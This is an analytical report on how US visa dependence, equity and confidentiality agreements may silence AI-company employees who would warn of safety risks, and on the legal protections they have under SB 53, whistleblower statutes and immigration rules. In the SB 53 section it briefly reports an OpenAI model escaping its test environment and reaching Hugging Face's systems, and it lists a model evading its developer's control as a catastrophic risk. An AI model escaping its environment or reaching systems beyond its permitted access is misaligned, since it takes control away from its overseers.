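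The analysis contains no survey or testimony of visa holders, and no case of an employee who stayed silent because of a visa. But Gitau and colleagues were proposing changes to a bill, including protection for immigration status, and lawmakers don't need to wait until someone is harmed to close a gap in the law. Public cases would probably be rare anyway, because a visa holder who has decided that speaking is too dangerous is unlikely to say so under her own name.

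Traversy's statement about his colleagues is the closest thing to direct testimony, because Google is one of the leading AI developers. But it is a secondhand account, and it describes how people felt without identifying anything they had failed to report. It also concerns fair treatment at work, which is a poor guide to whether someone would report a failed safety test.

Gitau and colleagues also use the phrase "chilling effect" when discussing confidentiality agreements, and they expect the possible loss of shares to deter people too. They describe three deterrents, visas, agreements and shares, that may affect the same employee at once, but don't estimate which is strongest. There is a well-documented case for shares and agreements, but not for visas.

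### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff criticise them and report risks without retaliation. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes how the letter came about.

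| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

Four of the five current employees hid their names, compared with two of the eight former employees. The numbers are tiny, but people seem to be more cautious while a company still employs them, which would be true of citizens as well as visa holders. AIWI doesn't give anyone's reason for anonymity or identify anyone's immigration status, so neither the six anonymous people nor the seven named ones can count as evidence of whether visas silenced people.

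A foreign national who signed a letter or resigned in protest may not have depended on a US work visa. They might have had a green card for years or have married an American, or they might work at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, where they wouldn't need a US visa. A counterexample would be a person who has said publicly that they depended on a sponsor when they signed or resigned. Even then, one case would show only that a visa doesn't silence everyone.

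Events before the letter are better evidence of how money affects speaking out. OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements that permanently barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety there, refused even though his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at between $1.7 million and $2 million. According to a post that AIWI cites, more than 500 people may have signed.

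After Kokotajlo's refusal became public in May 2024, OpenAI announced that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. It also released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. We can't tell how many of them would have spoken out without that promise. But the agreements were meant to prevent criticism, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "everyone signed" until Kokotajlo refused. AIWI's account contains no comparable record of a company using a visa to prevent criticism.

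The signatories' later careers also bear on the fear that nobody will hire a known dissenter. AIWI reports that two of the former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Neel Nanda, the only current employee who gave his name, still leads a team at Google DeepMind. But these signatories had strong reputations, and a public letter endorsed by three famous AI scientists is a fairly respectable form of dissent. An unknown engineer whose manager describes her as difficult may have a much harder time getting hired.

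### Other reasons to keep quiet

Suppose a survey found that visa holders at AI companies raise half as many concerns as citizens do. Several things could explain the gap, an obvious one being their dependence on a sponsor. When we would expect a person's behaviour to change depends on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Why visa holders might speak less | When they would start to speak more |
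|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Dismissal could cost them the right to stay | When they get a green card, or have had an adjustment application pending for 180 days |
| Seniority | They are younger or newer and have less influence | On promotion, or gradually with experience |
| Equity | They would lose a larger amount in unvested shares | When shares vest or they can sell them |
| Culture | They learned not to contradict a manager in public | Gradually, whatever their status |
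| Selection | They trust the company more than the citizens who work there do | Not at any particular time |

The seniority explanation has some support. In its 2011 report, GAO said that H-1B workers were probably younger and more highly educated than citizens in similar occupations, and probably included more recent graduates. New graduates at an AI company may hesitate to challenge a well-known scientist even if they are US citizens. If this explanation is right, the difference should shrink or disappear between people of the same age and length of service.

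Equity is large enough to deter any employee from speaking out. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in shares. But citizens receive shares too, so equity explains a gap between the two groups only if visa holders have more of it to lose. They might, if they joined more recently and most of their shares have yet to vest. A visa holder who loses her job loses shares and status on the same day, so both add to *L* in the model and neither makes the other less important.

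The effect of national culture is easy to overstate. People from India or China don't all have the same attitude to authority, and many have spent years at American universities where students are expected to argue. Companies also have their own cultures, so an engineer may speak freely at one AI developer and hardly at all at another, even though their nationality and visa haven't changed.

Selection can make visa holders either less or more likely to dissent than their colleagues. A person who moves across the world to join an AI company may believe in it more strongly than a colleague who grew up nearby, and so see less to object to. Or she may have come because she is worried about the technology and wants to make it safer. Dissent can also affect who stays. If a company fires a visa holder for dissent and she leaves the country, a later survey of its staff will omit her but include colleagues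 who kept quiet.

### Testing it with green cards

A good test would follow the same people before and after they get green cards. Their culture and upbringing stay the same, so neither could explain a sudden change. Economists have used this method to study job changes. An AI company could use it to study dissent by matching immigration records to the number of concerns each employee raised. An outside researcher would need to do the matching, because staff might reasonably fear a list that links their visas to their complaints.

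Simply comparing employees before and after they get green cards would still be misleading, because they would also be older and more senior by then, with more vested shares. Researchers could account for this by comparing them with citizens who joined in the same month, at the same level and with similar share grants. If both groups became more outspoken at the same rate, the green card would not be the reason.

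Timing also complicates the comparison, because a company decides when to start PERM and may start sooner for people it likes, including people who never cause trouble. The State Department's cutoff dates help avoid this problem, since neither the workers nor the company choose where they fall. If two Indian engineers in the same category have priority dates a month apart and the cutoff date falls between them, one can file for adjustment of status and the other can't. If the first engineer starts to raise more concerns once her application has been pending for 180 days, while the second does not, the most likely reason is that she no longer needs this employer to stay. One pair would prove nothing, but the cutoff dates move several times a year and divide many such pairs.

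The outcome researchers measure would matter as much as the groups they compare. Public dissent is so rare that a study of one company would probably miss an effect. Suppose 2% of citizens criticise their employer publicly in a given year, and dependence on a sponsor halves this to 1% among visa holders. A simple comparison would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic probably has at most 834 staff who depend on a sponsor. A study of formal concerns raised inside the company would need only about 350 people in each group if 40% of citizens and 30% of visa holders raised one.

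Because internal objections carry less risk than outside ones, researchers should also record what happens after a manager rejects a concern. If citizens escalated 10% of their rejected concerns and visa holders only 3%, a study that counted only first complaints would miss the difference.

Records also omit concerns that nobody raised. Researchers could estimate how many visa holders kept quiet by using a list experiment, which doesn't reveal which ones did. They would divide visa holders at random into two groups. The first group would see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed teams in the past year", and say only how many were true of them. The second would do the same with those four and a fifth: "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because of my immigration status." If the first group averaged 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20% of visa holders would have kept quiet for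 that reason. Even with 400 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so several companies would have to take part to provide enough people.

The proposal to abolish the 60-day grace period could provide another test. If it takes effect, the consequences of being fired will immediately become worse for H-1B and O-1 staff, but not for citizens or permanent residents. A company that had already measured how often each group raised concerns could see within a few months whether visa holders had begun to raise them less often. It would have to start measuring before the final rule came out, because people may become more careful as soon as they hear of it.

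## Which US laws protect a visa holder who reports a problem?

The safety engineer in San Francisco has fairly good legal protection for her job but very little for her right to stay in the US. Several laws bar an AI company from firing her for certain reports, and she can sue under them regardless of her nationality, but none of them can extend her stay. A few immigration rules can, but they mostly cover complaints about pay and working conditions, or workers who are already far along in the green card process.

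The table asks two questions of each law: whether it covers her and her report, and whether its remedy reaches her immigration status.

| Law | Does it cover a report about a dangerous AI model? | Can it protect her status? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, if she works on serious risks and the danger is catastrophic | No |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company broke a law | No |
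| California's bans on immigration threats | Only if the company uses her status to punish her for exercising her rights as an employee | No, though they may deter a threat |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Only at public companies, and only if the problem involves fraud or securities rules | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Only if she reports a securities violation to the financial regulator | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | Rarely; it covers employees acting together over working conditions | No |
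| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes, if Congress passes it | No |
| H-1B retaliation rules | No; they cover breaches of the labor condition application | Yes, if USCIS agrees |
| Compelling-circumstances permit | Possibly | It lets her stay and work for a year, but only if she has an approved I-140 |
| Deferred action in labor disputes | Only the dispute over her dismissal | It postpones deportation without giving her status |

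The employment laws apply to foreign nationals and citizens alike. SB 53 protects employees with certain duties and has no citizenship requirement. A general California statute gives workers all the protections of state employment law regardless of immigration status, except reinstatement where federal law forbids it. In *Sure-Tan v. NLRB* (1984), the Supreme Court held that even workers with no legal status count as employees under the National Labor Relations Act.

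### Warnings of catastrophe under SB 53

Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, California protected employees who reported that a company had broken a law, but releasing a dangerous AI model may not be illegal. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that finds its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks and releases it with weak safeguards. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have had any legal recourse.

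SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, identified only two in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Others have probably passed the threshold since then with newer models, though companies don't always publish how much computing they use.

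California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI pointed out that this could be read broadly to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly to include only the team that handles catastrophic risks. The San Francisco engineer very likely qualifies because she tests models for dangerous behaviour. A product engineer who found the same fault by accident might not. SB 53 does not protect contractors or the staff of outside testing organisations, although they do some of the same work.

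The danger she reports must also be large. It has to involve a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. And it has to come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
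- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had predicted this could have cited the third item on the list, but might have struggled to show that it could injure 50 people or cost $1 billion. The paper also describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, SB 53's definition of catastrophe leaves out most concerns about chatbots' effects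 on children.

The engineer's protection also depends on whom she tells. SB 53 protects her if she tells California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect warnings to journalists or to the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though the same law requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. If she used that office's public form to warn of a danger that broke no law, she might lose her protection.

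SB 53 exempts a visa holder's report from public records requests, but lets the Attorney General share it with the federal government. The Attorney General must first consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the provision on sharing reports doesn't mention risks to the employee. Nothing suggests that the state would send such a report to immigration officials, but a cautious person might still hesitate to report.

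Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and give whoever files a report monthly updates on the company's response. Anonymity won't help much if she is one of two people who understand the faulty test. LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. If her name came out and a court thought her belief sincere but poorly founded, she could have no claim.

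SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December 2026 that none of the three main federal bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws.

### Reports that the company broke a law

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code 1102.5, protects employees in every industry who reasonably believe that their employer has broken a law and report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with it. SB 53 made this older law much more useful to AI staff by creating new legal duties for AI companies, which gave staff more kinds of violations they could report under its protection.

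Under SB 53, a developer above the $500 million threshold must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and not mislead people about whether it does. Suppose the framework promises a reliable test for the dangerous behaviour before any release, but the engineer's manager decides to release the model without one. The engineer can report a breach of the law without having to show that anyone could die, and she has this protection even if a court would not count her as a "covered employee". This is probably her stronger claim, though it depends on what her employer chose to promise.

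She also has to prove why the company fired her, which another California law, SB 497, makes easier. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* lists 1102.5 among the sections the presumption covers. The law firm LCW instead describes the presumption as part of section 98.6, which bans retaliation for several kinds of activity, including some whistleblowing under 1102.5.

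For most workers these two descriptions have the same effect, but the difference could matter for AI staff. Section 98.6 refers to Chapter 5 of that part of the Labor Code, which contains 1102.5, but SB 53 put its protection for warnings of catastrophe in a new Chapter 5.1. An engineer who reports a breach of the company's framework should therefore get the presumption, but one who reports only a danger may not.

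The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that it fired her for another reason, such as a poor performance review. She must then show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, which is the ordinary standard in civil cases. If she does, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. These rules favour the employee and apply to reports under both SB 53 and 1102.5.

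Lawyers disagree about how much a visa holder could win under SB 53. Two whistleblower lawyers, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), criticised the law for not explicitly letting employees recover lost earnings or compensation for distress. LawAI thought a successful whistleblower would be entitled to damages. SB 53 itself provides for lawyers' fees and court orders. It also preserves her remedies under other laws, so her position is stronger if she also reported a breach of the law. She could also sue for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, a claim California courts have long recognised.

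The Labor Code also sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. SB 497 would direct the penalty to the employee, according to an early analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023). For an engineer paid $400,000 a year, $10,000 is about nine days' pay.

### Threats about immigration status

Sections 244 and 1019 of California's Labor Code forbid employers from reporting workers to the immigration authorities, or threatening to, for exercising their rights under employment law. Equal Rights Advocates, a non-profit group, noted that California already presumed retaliation in immigration-related cases before SB 497 extended the presumption to other complaints.

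These bans work best against an employer who threatens to report an undocumented worker, such as a cook. An H-1B engineer's employer must notify the government whenever her job ends, and a court would be unlikely to punish it for doing so. But if her manager had warned her that the company would contact USCIS if she complained, the warning would be the kind of threat the law forbids and good evidence that she lost her job for complaining.

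The bans on threats don't protect a visa holder if the company punishes her without contacting anybody, for example by neglecting her PERM application. She would need to rely on the general bans on retaliation and prove that the company would otherwise have gone ahead with the application. That is difficult because no law required the company to sponsor her for a green card.

### Fraud and working conditions

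The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report fraud or breaches of rules made by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. It covers staff at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and would cover Anthropic's once the company's shares are registered. Reporting a safety problem qualifies if the company has also deceived investors about it. For example, if a company tells shareholders that its model passed every safety test, an engineer who reports that it failed one may be protected. She probably isn't protected if the company has told shareholders nothing about testing.

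Small details about who the law covers have decided many of these cases. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled that it also covers contractors' employees.

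An employee must file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within 180 days. The Labor Department can order her employer to take her back once it finds reasonable cause to believe that she suffered retaliation, without waiting for a full hearing. If the department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days of her filing, she can sue in federal court. Each of those periods is three times as long as a visa holder's 60-day grace period.

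The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and allows six years or more to sue. It can apply to private companies that sell shares to investors. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an engineer fired after telling only her manager can't use it. The SEC pays rewards to people whose information leads to large fines. Bullock and Arnold put the total at more than $2.2 billion since 2012. Foreign nationals can receive these rewards, even after leaving the country, but the money usually arrives years after the report.

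The National Labor Relations Act protects employees, other than supervisors, who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It would normally cover the Google workers who signed a petition about job security. It is much less likely to cover an engineer who reports by herself that a model could harm the public. Its coverage of the people who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter is less clear, because they acted together and asked for protection from retaliation, which is a working condition, but their main argument was about dangers to the public.

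### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would fill several of these gaps in employment law. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and has no 50-person threshold. It would protect reports that a company broke federal law in developing or using AI, or failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold note that it would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's models or technical secrets.

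She could report to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. If the company retaliated, she could seek her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. She would have six years to bring a claim, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that came later, with a limit of ten years. The company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement or a compulsory arbitration clause to stop her.

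Gitau and colleagues support the bill but are concerned about the words "failure to appropriately respond". Under that wording, a worker who reported a danger would have to show that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. If the company had ordered even a superficial second test, it could argue that it had responded and that the law therefore didn't protect her.

They also describe the bill as leaving immigration status "untouched". This is true of the remedies, but the list of forbidden acts is wider because it ends with discrimination "in any other manner". If a company withdrew an engineer's green card petition to punish her for reporting a problem, a court could well treat that as retaliation. However, the court could only order the company to pay her or rehire her, and USCIS would still decide whether she could stay in the country.

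The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has made slow progress. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By October 2026, the full House had passed one version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The whistleblower amendment will take effect only if both chambers agree on a final text that includes it.

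### Rules written for H-1B workers

One immigration law deals directly with whistleblowing. An employer that files a labor condition application may not threaten, blacklist, fire or otherwise punish a worker who reports that the employer broke the promises in that application. The law also protects former employees and people who help an investigation.

In some ways this rule gives workers more protection than SB 53. It protects a worker who tells her employer "or any other person", which could include a journalist. It doesn't require a minimum amount of harm. Congress also told the government to set up a process that would let a worker who complains of retaliation look for another job in the United States, if she is otherwise eligible to stay and work.

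Under the corresponding regulation, 8 CFR 214.2(h)(20), a worker who loses H-1B status because of retaliation may be able to regain it. Suppose a company fires an H-1B programmer for reporting that it paid him less than the required wage, and he finds a new sponsor four months later. If the new employer files a petition with credible evidence of the retaliation, USCIS may attribute his loss of status to "extraordinary circumstances" and excuse it, so that he can return to H-1B status without going abroad. DHS added this rule in 2016, in the same reforms that created the grace period.

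USCIS may excuse the lapse but doesn't have to, so the programmer can't know when he complains whether it will. He also can't work during those four months. Still, no other rule connects retaliation so directly to an H-1B worker's status.

This rule doesn't cover a warning about an AI model, because an employer doesn't promise to test its models properly in a labor condition application. The employer promises to pay at least the required wage, to offer working conditions that don't harm those of similar workers, to tell its staff about the application, and not to use H-1B workers during a strike. Some employers make further promises about not replacing American workers. An engineer fired for saying that a model could help make a biological weapon therefore has less protection for her immigration status than a programmer fired for saying that he was underpaid.

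If her employer also moved her to a distant office without filing the paperwork and she reported that too, the H-1B rule would protect the second report. But she would have to show that the company punished her for that report, even though it had a far stronger motive to punish her for the first. O-1, L-1 and TN workers can't use the rule because their employers don't file labor condition applications.

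USCIS also has a general power to excuse lapses in status caused by extraordinary circumstances beyond a worker's control. An engineer fired for reporting an AI safety problem could reasonably argue that her lapse qualifies, but no regulation lists her situation as grounds for an excuse.

### The compelling-circumstances permit

The compelling-circumstances permit is the immigration protection most likely to help someone who has reported an AI danger. DHS's example of employer retaliation describes a worker in a dispute over an employer's illegal or dishonest conduct, and isn't limited to disputes about pay or labor condition applications. A copy of a complaint to the Attorney General or a court would be useful evidence. Losing a job is not normally enough by itself to qualify.

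The permit suits the Indian engineer whose petition USCIS approved in 2016, but most people hired recently can't use it because it requires an approved I-140. A French colleague in EB-1 with an approved I-140 can't use it either, but only because she can apply for a green card.

H-1B, O-1 and L-1 holders can apply for the permit, including during the grace period, but workers on TN status or STEM OPT cannot. USCIS can renew it. The permit allows work for almost any employer, including a non-profit that has never sponsored a visa, so it could be very useful to a safety researcher who wants to stay in her field.

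She can't start work until USCIS approves the permit, and once she works under it she loses her H-1B status. To get that status back, she would normally need a new petition and a trip abroad. When she reached the front of the green card queue, she might also have to apply through a consulate abroad instead of from inside the country.

### Deferred action

Deferred action is a decision to give someone's deportation a low priority. In January 2023 DHS opened a central process through which workers who had suffered or witnessed labor law violations could request it. A labor agency had to write in support, usually explaining that it needed workers to speak freely to its investigators. A worker with deferred action could then apply for a work permit.

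An AI engineer could enter this process indirectly, by complaining that the company fired her for her report to the Attorney General. That complaint is a labor dispute, but the report itself isn't, because it concerns public safety. She would need California's Labor Commissioner, or another labor agency, to take enough interest to write the letter.

It is unclear whether DHS still grants these requests, so she couldn't safely rely on one when deciding to speak. The department has also proposed new limits on the work permits. Its *Clarification of Discretionary Employment Authorization for Certain Aliens* (2026) would keep permits for people with deferred action but require them to show that they deserve one as a matter of discretion. To renew, they would need a job or prospective job with an employer that uses E-Verify, the government's system for checking the right to work. Certain events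 would end a permit automatically. The public could comment on the proposal until 4 August 2026.

People with deferred action already have to show a financial need to work, and the proposal would keep that test. Farmworkers can usually pass it, but an engineer with savings from several years at an AI company might not.

The proposal wouldn't end the compelling-circumstances permit, but one of its rules would also apply to people seeking that permit. USCIS would generally refuse a permit to anyone arrested for or charged with a crime, whatever the outcome, unless there was a strong public interest in granting it. An engineer arrested at a protest outside her former employer's offices could be refused a permit under this rule even if prosecutors dropped the case.

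### Why winning may come too late

Suppose the engineer leaves the country in February and wins her case a year later. The usual remedies are her old job and the pay she missed. Both are harder to give someone who has lost her immigration status.

To return to the job, she needs a new H-1B petition if the company has withdrawn the old one, and she may also need a new visa. A court can order the company to offer her the job and could probably order it to sign the forms, but a state court can't order a consulate to give her an interview.

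Back pay raises a different problem because of *Hoffman Plastic Compounds v. NLRB* (2002). Hoffman had laid off José Castro in 1989 for supporting a union. Years later, at a hearing to decide how much it owed him, he said he had been born in Mexico and had used a friend's birth certificate to get the job. The National Labor Relations Board awarded him $66,951 in back pay. The Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four, reasoning that he could not lawfully have earned those wages and had obtained the job by fraud.

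The engineer, by contrast, got her job lawfully and could have kept earning her wages until 2028 if the company had not fired her. It would be odd to let the company pay her less because its own illegal act ended her status. The decision also concerned the Board's power to choose a remedy, whereas Dodd-Frank itself prescribes double back pay.

But the earlier *Sure-Tan* decision could be a problem for her, and a company's lawyers would certainly quote it. The Court said that back pay should stop during any period when workers were not lawfully entitled to be present and employed in the United States. Read literally, this would apply to the engineer from the end of her grace period, whether she stayed or left.

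California has its own version of the rule. In *Salas v. Sierra Chemical Co.* (2014), the state's Supreme Court allowed workers without permission to work to sue under California employment law, but not to recover lost pay for the time after the employer discovered they were ineligible. That limit makes sense for a worker who hid his status, but a court might decline to apply it to an H-1B worker, whose employer knew her status from the start and ended it by firing her. The law on this doesn't seem to be settled.

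If a court counted a full year of lost pay, she would receive $400,000 less anything she had earned elsewhere, but only about $66,000 if it stopped counting after the 60 days. Uncertainty over which applies would weaken her position in settlement talks, even if she was eventually going to win.

### One report, two timetables

On 21 November 2026, the San Francisco engineer reports to the Attorney General that the company is about to release a model that can carry out cyberattacks without human direction, that an attack on a hospital network could kill more than 50 people, and that because the test is faulty, nobody has checked the safeguards properly. She also writes that the company's published framework promised a working test. Twenty days later, on 11 December, the company fires her, citing poor performance.

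She has a strong case. Testing models for dangerous behaviour should make her a covered employee, the danger fits SB 53's definition, and the law protects reports to the Attorney General. Because she also reported a breach of the framework, she can rely on section 1102.5 and should get the 90-day presumption, which runs until 19 February. The company will have to explain why her performance became unacceptable less than three weeks after her report. Good reviews from earlier in the year would help her.

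Suppose she hires a lawyer, and they sue the company and deliver the papers to it on Monday 21 December. She has an H-1B and no approved I-140. The table shows her case alongside her immigration deadlines.

| Date | Her retaliation case | Her right to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | The company fires her | Last day of paid work; the company must tell USCIS |
| 14 December | First weekday on which she can ask a court for an urgent order | Day 3 of 60 |
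| 21 December | The company receives the lawsuit | Day 10 |
| 20 January 2027 | The company's formal response is due | Day 40 |
| 25 January | The two sides may be arguing over documents | Last day to accept an offer, if the new employer needs 15 days to file |
| 9 February | A trial is probably many months away | Day 60: she needs a petition or another application on file, or must leave |
| 11 December | Last day to complain to the state Labor Commissioner | She may have been abroad for ten months |
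| 21 December | The court aims to have finished three-quarters of cases filed on the same day as hers | The same |

If her contract requires arbitration, the company may be able to move the dispute there and keep it out of public court. Arbitration could be faster than a trial, but she would still be unlikely to get a final award by 9 February.

An urgent court order is the only remedy that could arrive in time. Under SB 53, a judge can grant temporary relief if the worker shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, which is much easier than proving her whole case. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from speaking out. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. But the company could still fire her for something unrelated to her report, so she would need some evidence against its account of her performance from the start.

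The order's terms would matter as much as its timing. If a judge put her back in her job before the company withdrew its H-1B petition, she could probably keep working under the existing approval. If the company had already withdrawn the petition, the order would need to make it file a new one. An order to keep paying her while she stayed at home would replace her salary, but USCIS might still decide that her employment had ended on 11 December.

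Her lawyer would therefore do better to prepare the request before she sends the report than after she is fired. A lawyer who handles only employment cases might reasonably start by collecting documents and writing the company a letter. Spending a month on this would do a citizen little harm, but it would use up half the time the engineer has to find a new sponsor.

If the request fails and she has to leave, she can continue the lawsuit from India and give evidence by video. The company may eventually pay her a substantial settlement. Without a grace period, she would have lost her status two days before the court next opened.

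## Can the government penalise foreign workers for what they say?

The government, as well as an employer, can punish a visa holder for speaking out. The State Department can refuse her a visa because of her past statements or work, and courts rarely intervene when the applicant is abroad. The First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, protects her much more inside the United States, though she may have to go through deportation proceedings before a judge considers her argument. No AI employee is publicly known to have lost a visa for criticising an AI company.

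### Social media checks

Since 15 December 2025, consular officers have reviewed the online presence of everyone applying for an H-1B visa, and of family members applying for H-4 visas. In its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting* (2025), the U.S. Department of State told these applicants to set all their social media profiles to "public". Students and exchange visitors were already subject to the review, so graduates on STEM OPT face it too if they need a new visa. The announcement didn't mention O-1 or L-1 applicants.

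Officers look for signs that an applicant is ineligible, including any threat to national security or public safety. The department did not say which posts would count against someone, and Penn Global's *Expansion of U.S. Department of State Enhanced Social Media Vetting* (2025) noted that the department had released no specific standards for H-1B cases. The University of Hawaii at Manoa's *U.S. Immigration Alert* (2025) warned staff that anything an officer saw as derogatory could lead to further screening, delay or refusal. The announcement doesn't suggest that criticism of a private company matters, but the San Francisco engineer can't find out in advance how an officer would read hers.

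The review won't affect her while she stays in the country. But if her company fires her and she has to leave, an officer deciding whether to give her a new visa could read anything she has published about the company.

### Workers stuck abroad

The new checks delayed visa appointments, sometimes by months. Allyn cited a Washington Post report that hundreds of people who had gone to India to renew H-1B visas had their appointments postponed. The State Department said it needed time to make sure no applicant was a threat.

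Google's law firm, Berry Appleman & Leiden, wrote to employees: "We recommend avoiding international travel at this time". Apple's firm, Fragomen, limited its warning to employees without a valid H-1B visa in their passports, who would need an appointment before they could return. It asked anyone who had to travel to discuss the risks first.

The immigration lawyer Hiba Mona Anver said in May 2026 that policy changes had kept employees in India, apart from their families, for months (Allwork.Space, *Immigration Expert Warns Companies Need 'Plan C' To Keep Top Employees*, 2026). She said many had still not returned, but she gave no number.

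The delays affected people regardless of what they had posted, so they are not evidence that the government punished anyone for their opinions. But they make a refusal or a long review harder on applicants, since an engineer waiting in Hyderabad may have a job, a home and children in California.

### The instruction on "censorship"

A separate State Department policy penalises particular kinds of work. On 2 December 2025 the department sent all US missions a cable about applicants who had been "complicit in" censoring Americans. Pamuk, a Reuters reporter who saw the cable, wrote that the policy covered all visa applicants but called for closer review of H-1B applicants because so many work in technology. Officers were to check the résumés and LinkedIn profiles of applicants and accompanying family members for work on misinformation, content moderation, fact-checking, compliance or online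 safety. NPR's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025) was based on its own copy of the cable.

The government has acknowledged the cable but never released it. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling by Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, gives the fullest official account of the policy. It traces the policy to a May 2025 memo, whose examples mostly concerned foreign officials, such as those who fine American platforms or threaten to arrest people for their posts. The cable extended the policy to ordinary jobs at technology companies.

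Later that December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk about penalties under European law. The other four ran non-profit groups that study online hate and disinformation or help people targeted by online abuse. One of them, Imran Ahmed, already lived in the United States with a green card. Rubio declared him deportable without advance notice, but another court temporarily blocked his detention.

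Ahmed's case shows that permanent residence, which frees a worker from her sponsor, does not protect her from this kind of penalty. Only citizens are fully exempt from deportation law.

### Could it reach AI staff?

The cable's wording could easily cover trust and safety staff at an AI company. They decide what a chatbot should refuse to write, ban accounts that use it for propaganda and check whether it repeats false claims. The term "compliance" is broader and could describe someone who makes sure a company follows its published safety framework under SB 53. Google, Meta and xAI also have ties to large online platforms, so some of their AI staff may have moderated posts in an earlier job.

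The policy less clearly covers a safety engineer who tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. She doesn't remove anyone's posts, so the government would have to stretch the word "censorship" to include her work. A hurried officer could still mistake "AI safety" on her résumé for censorship work.

The law behind the policy also makes it hard to use against many people for their speech. It lets the Secretary of State exclude or deport a foreigner whose presence could have serious foreign policy consequences. But he can't normally do this because of beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. To override that rule, he must personally decide that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. In exclusion cases he must also notify four committees of Congress, though a consulate can delay a visa for a long time without either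 step.

None of the five people Rubio named in December 2025 worked for an AI company, and there is no public report of the government using the policy against AI trust and safety staff. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this has never happened, because the State Department doesn't publish individual visa refusals and applicants may not learn the real reason they were refused.

The simple model of speaking out can include this risk. Let *q* be the chance that the government acts on what an engineer says, and *M* what she would lose if it did. She then speaks when

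*B* > *p* × *L* + *q* × *M*

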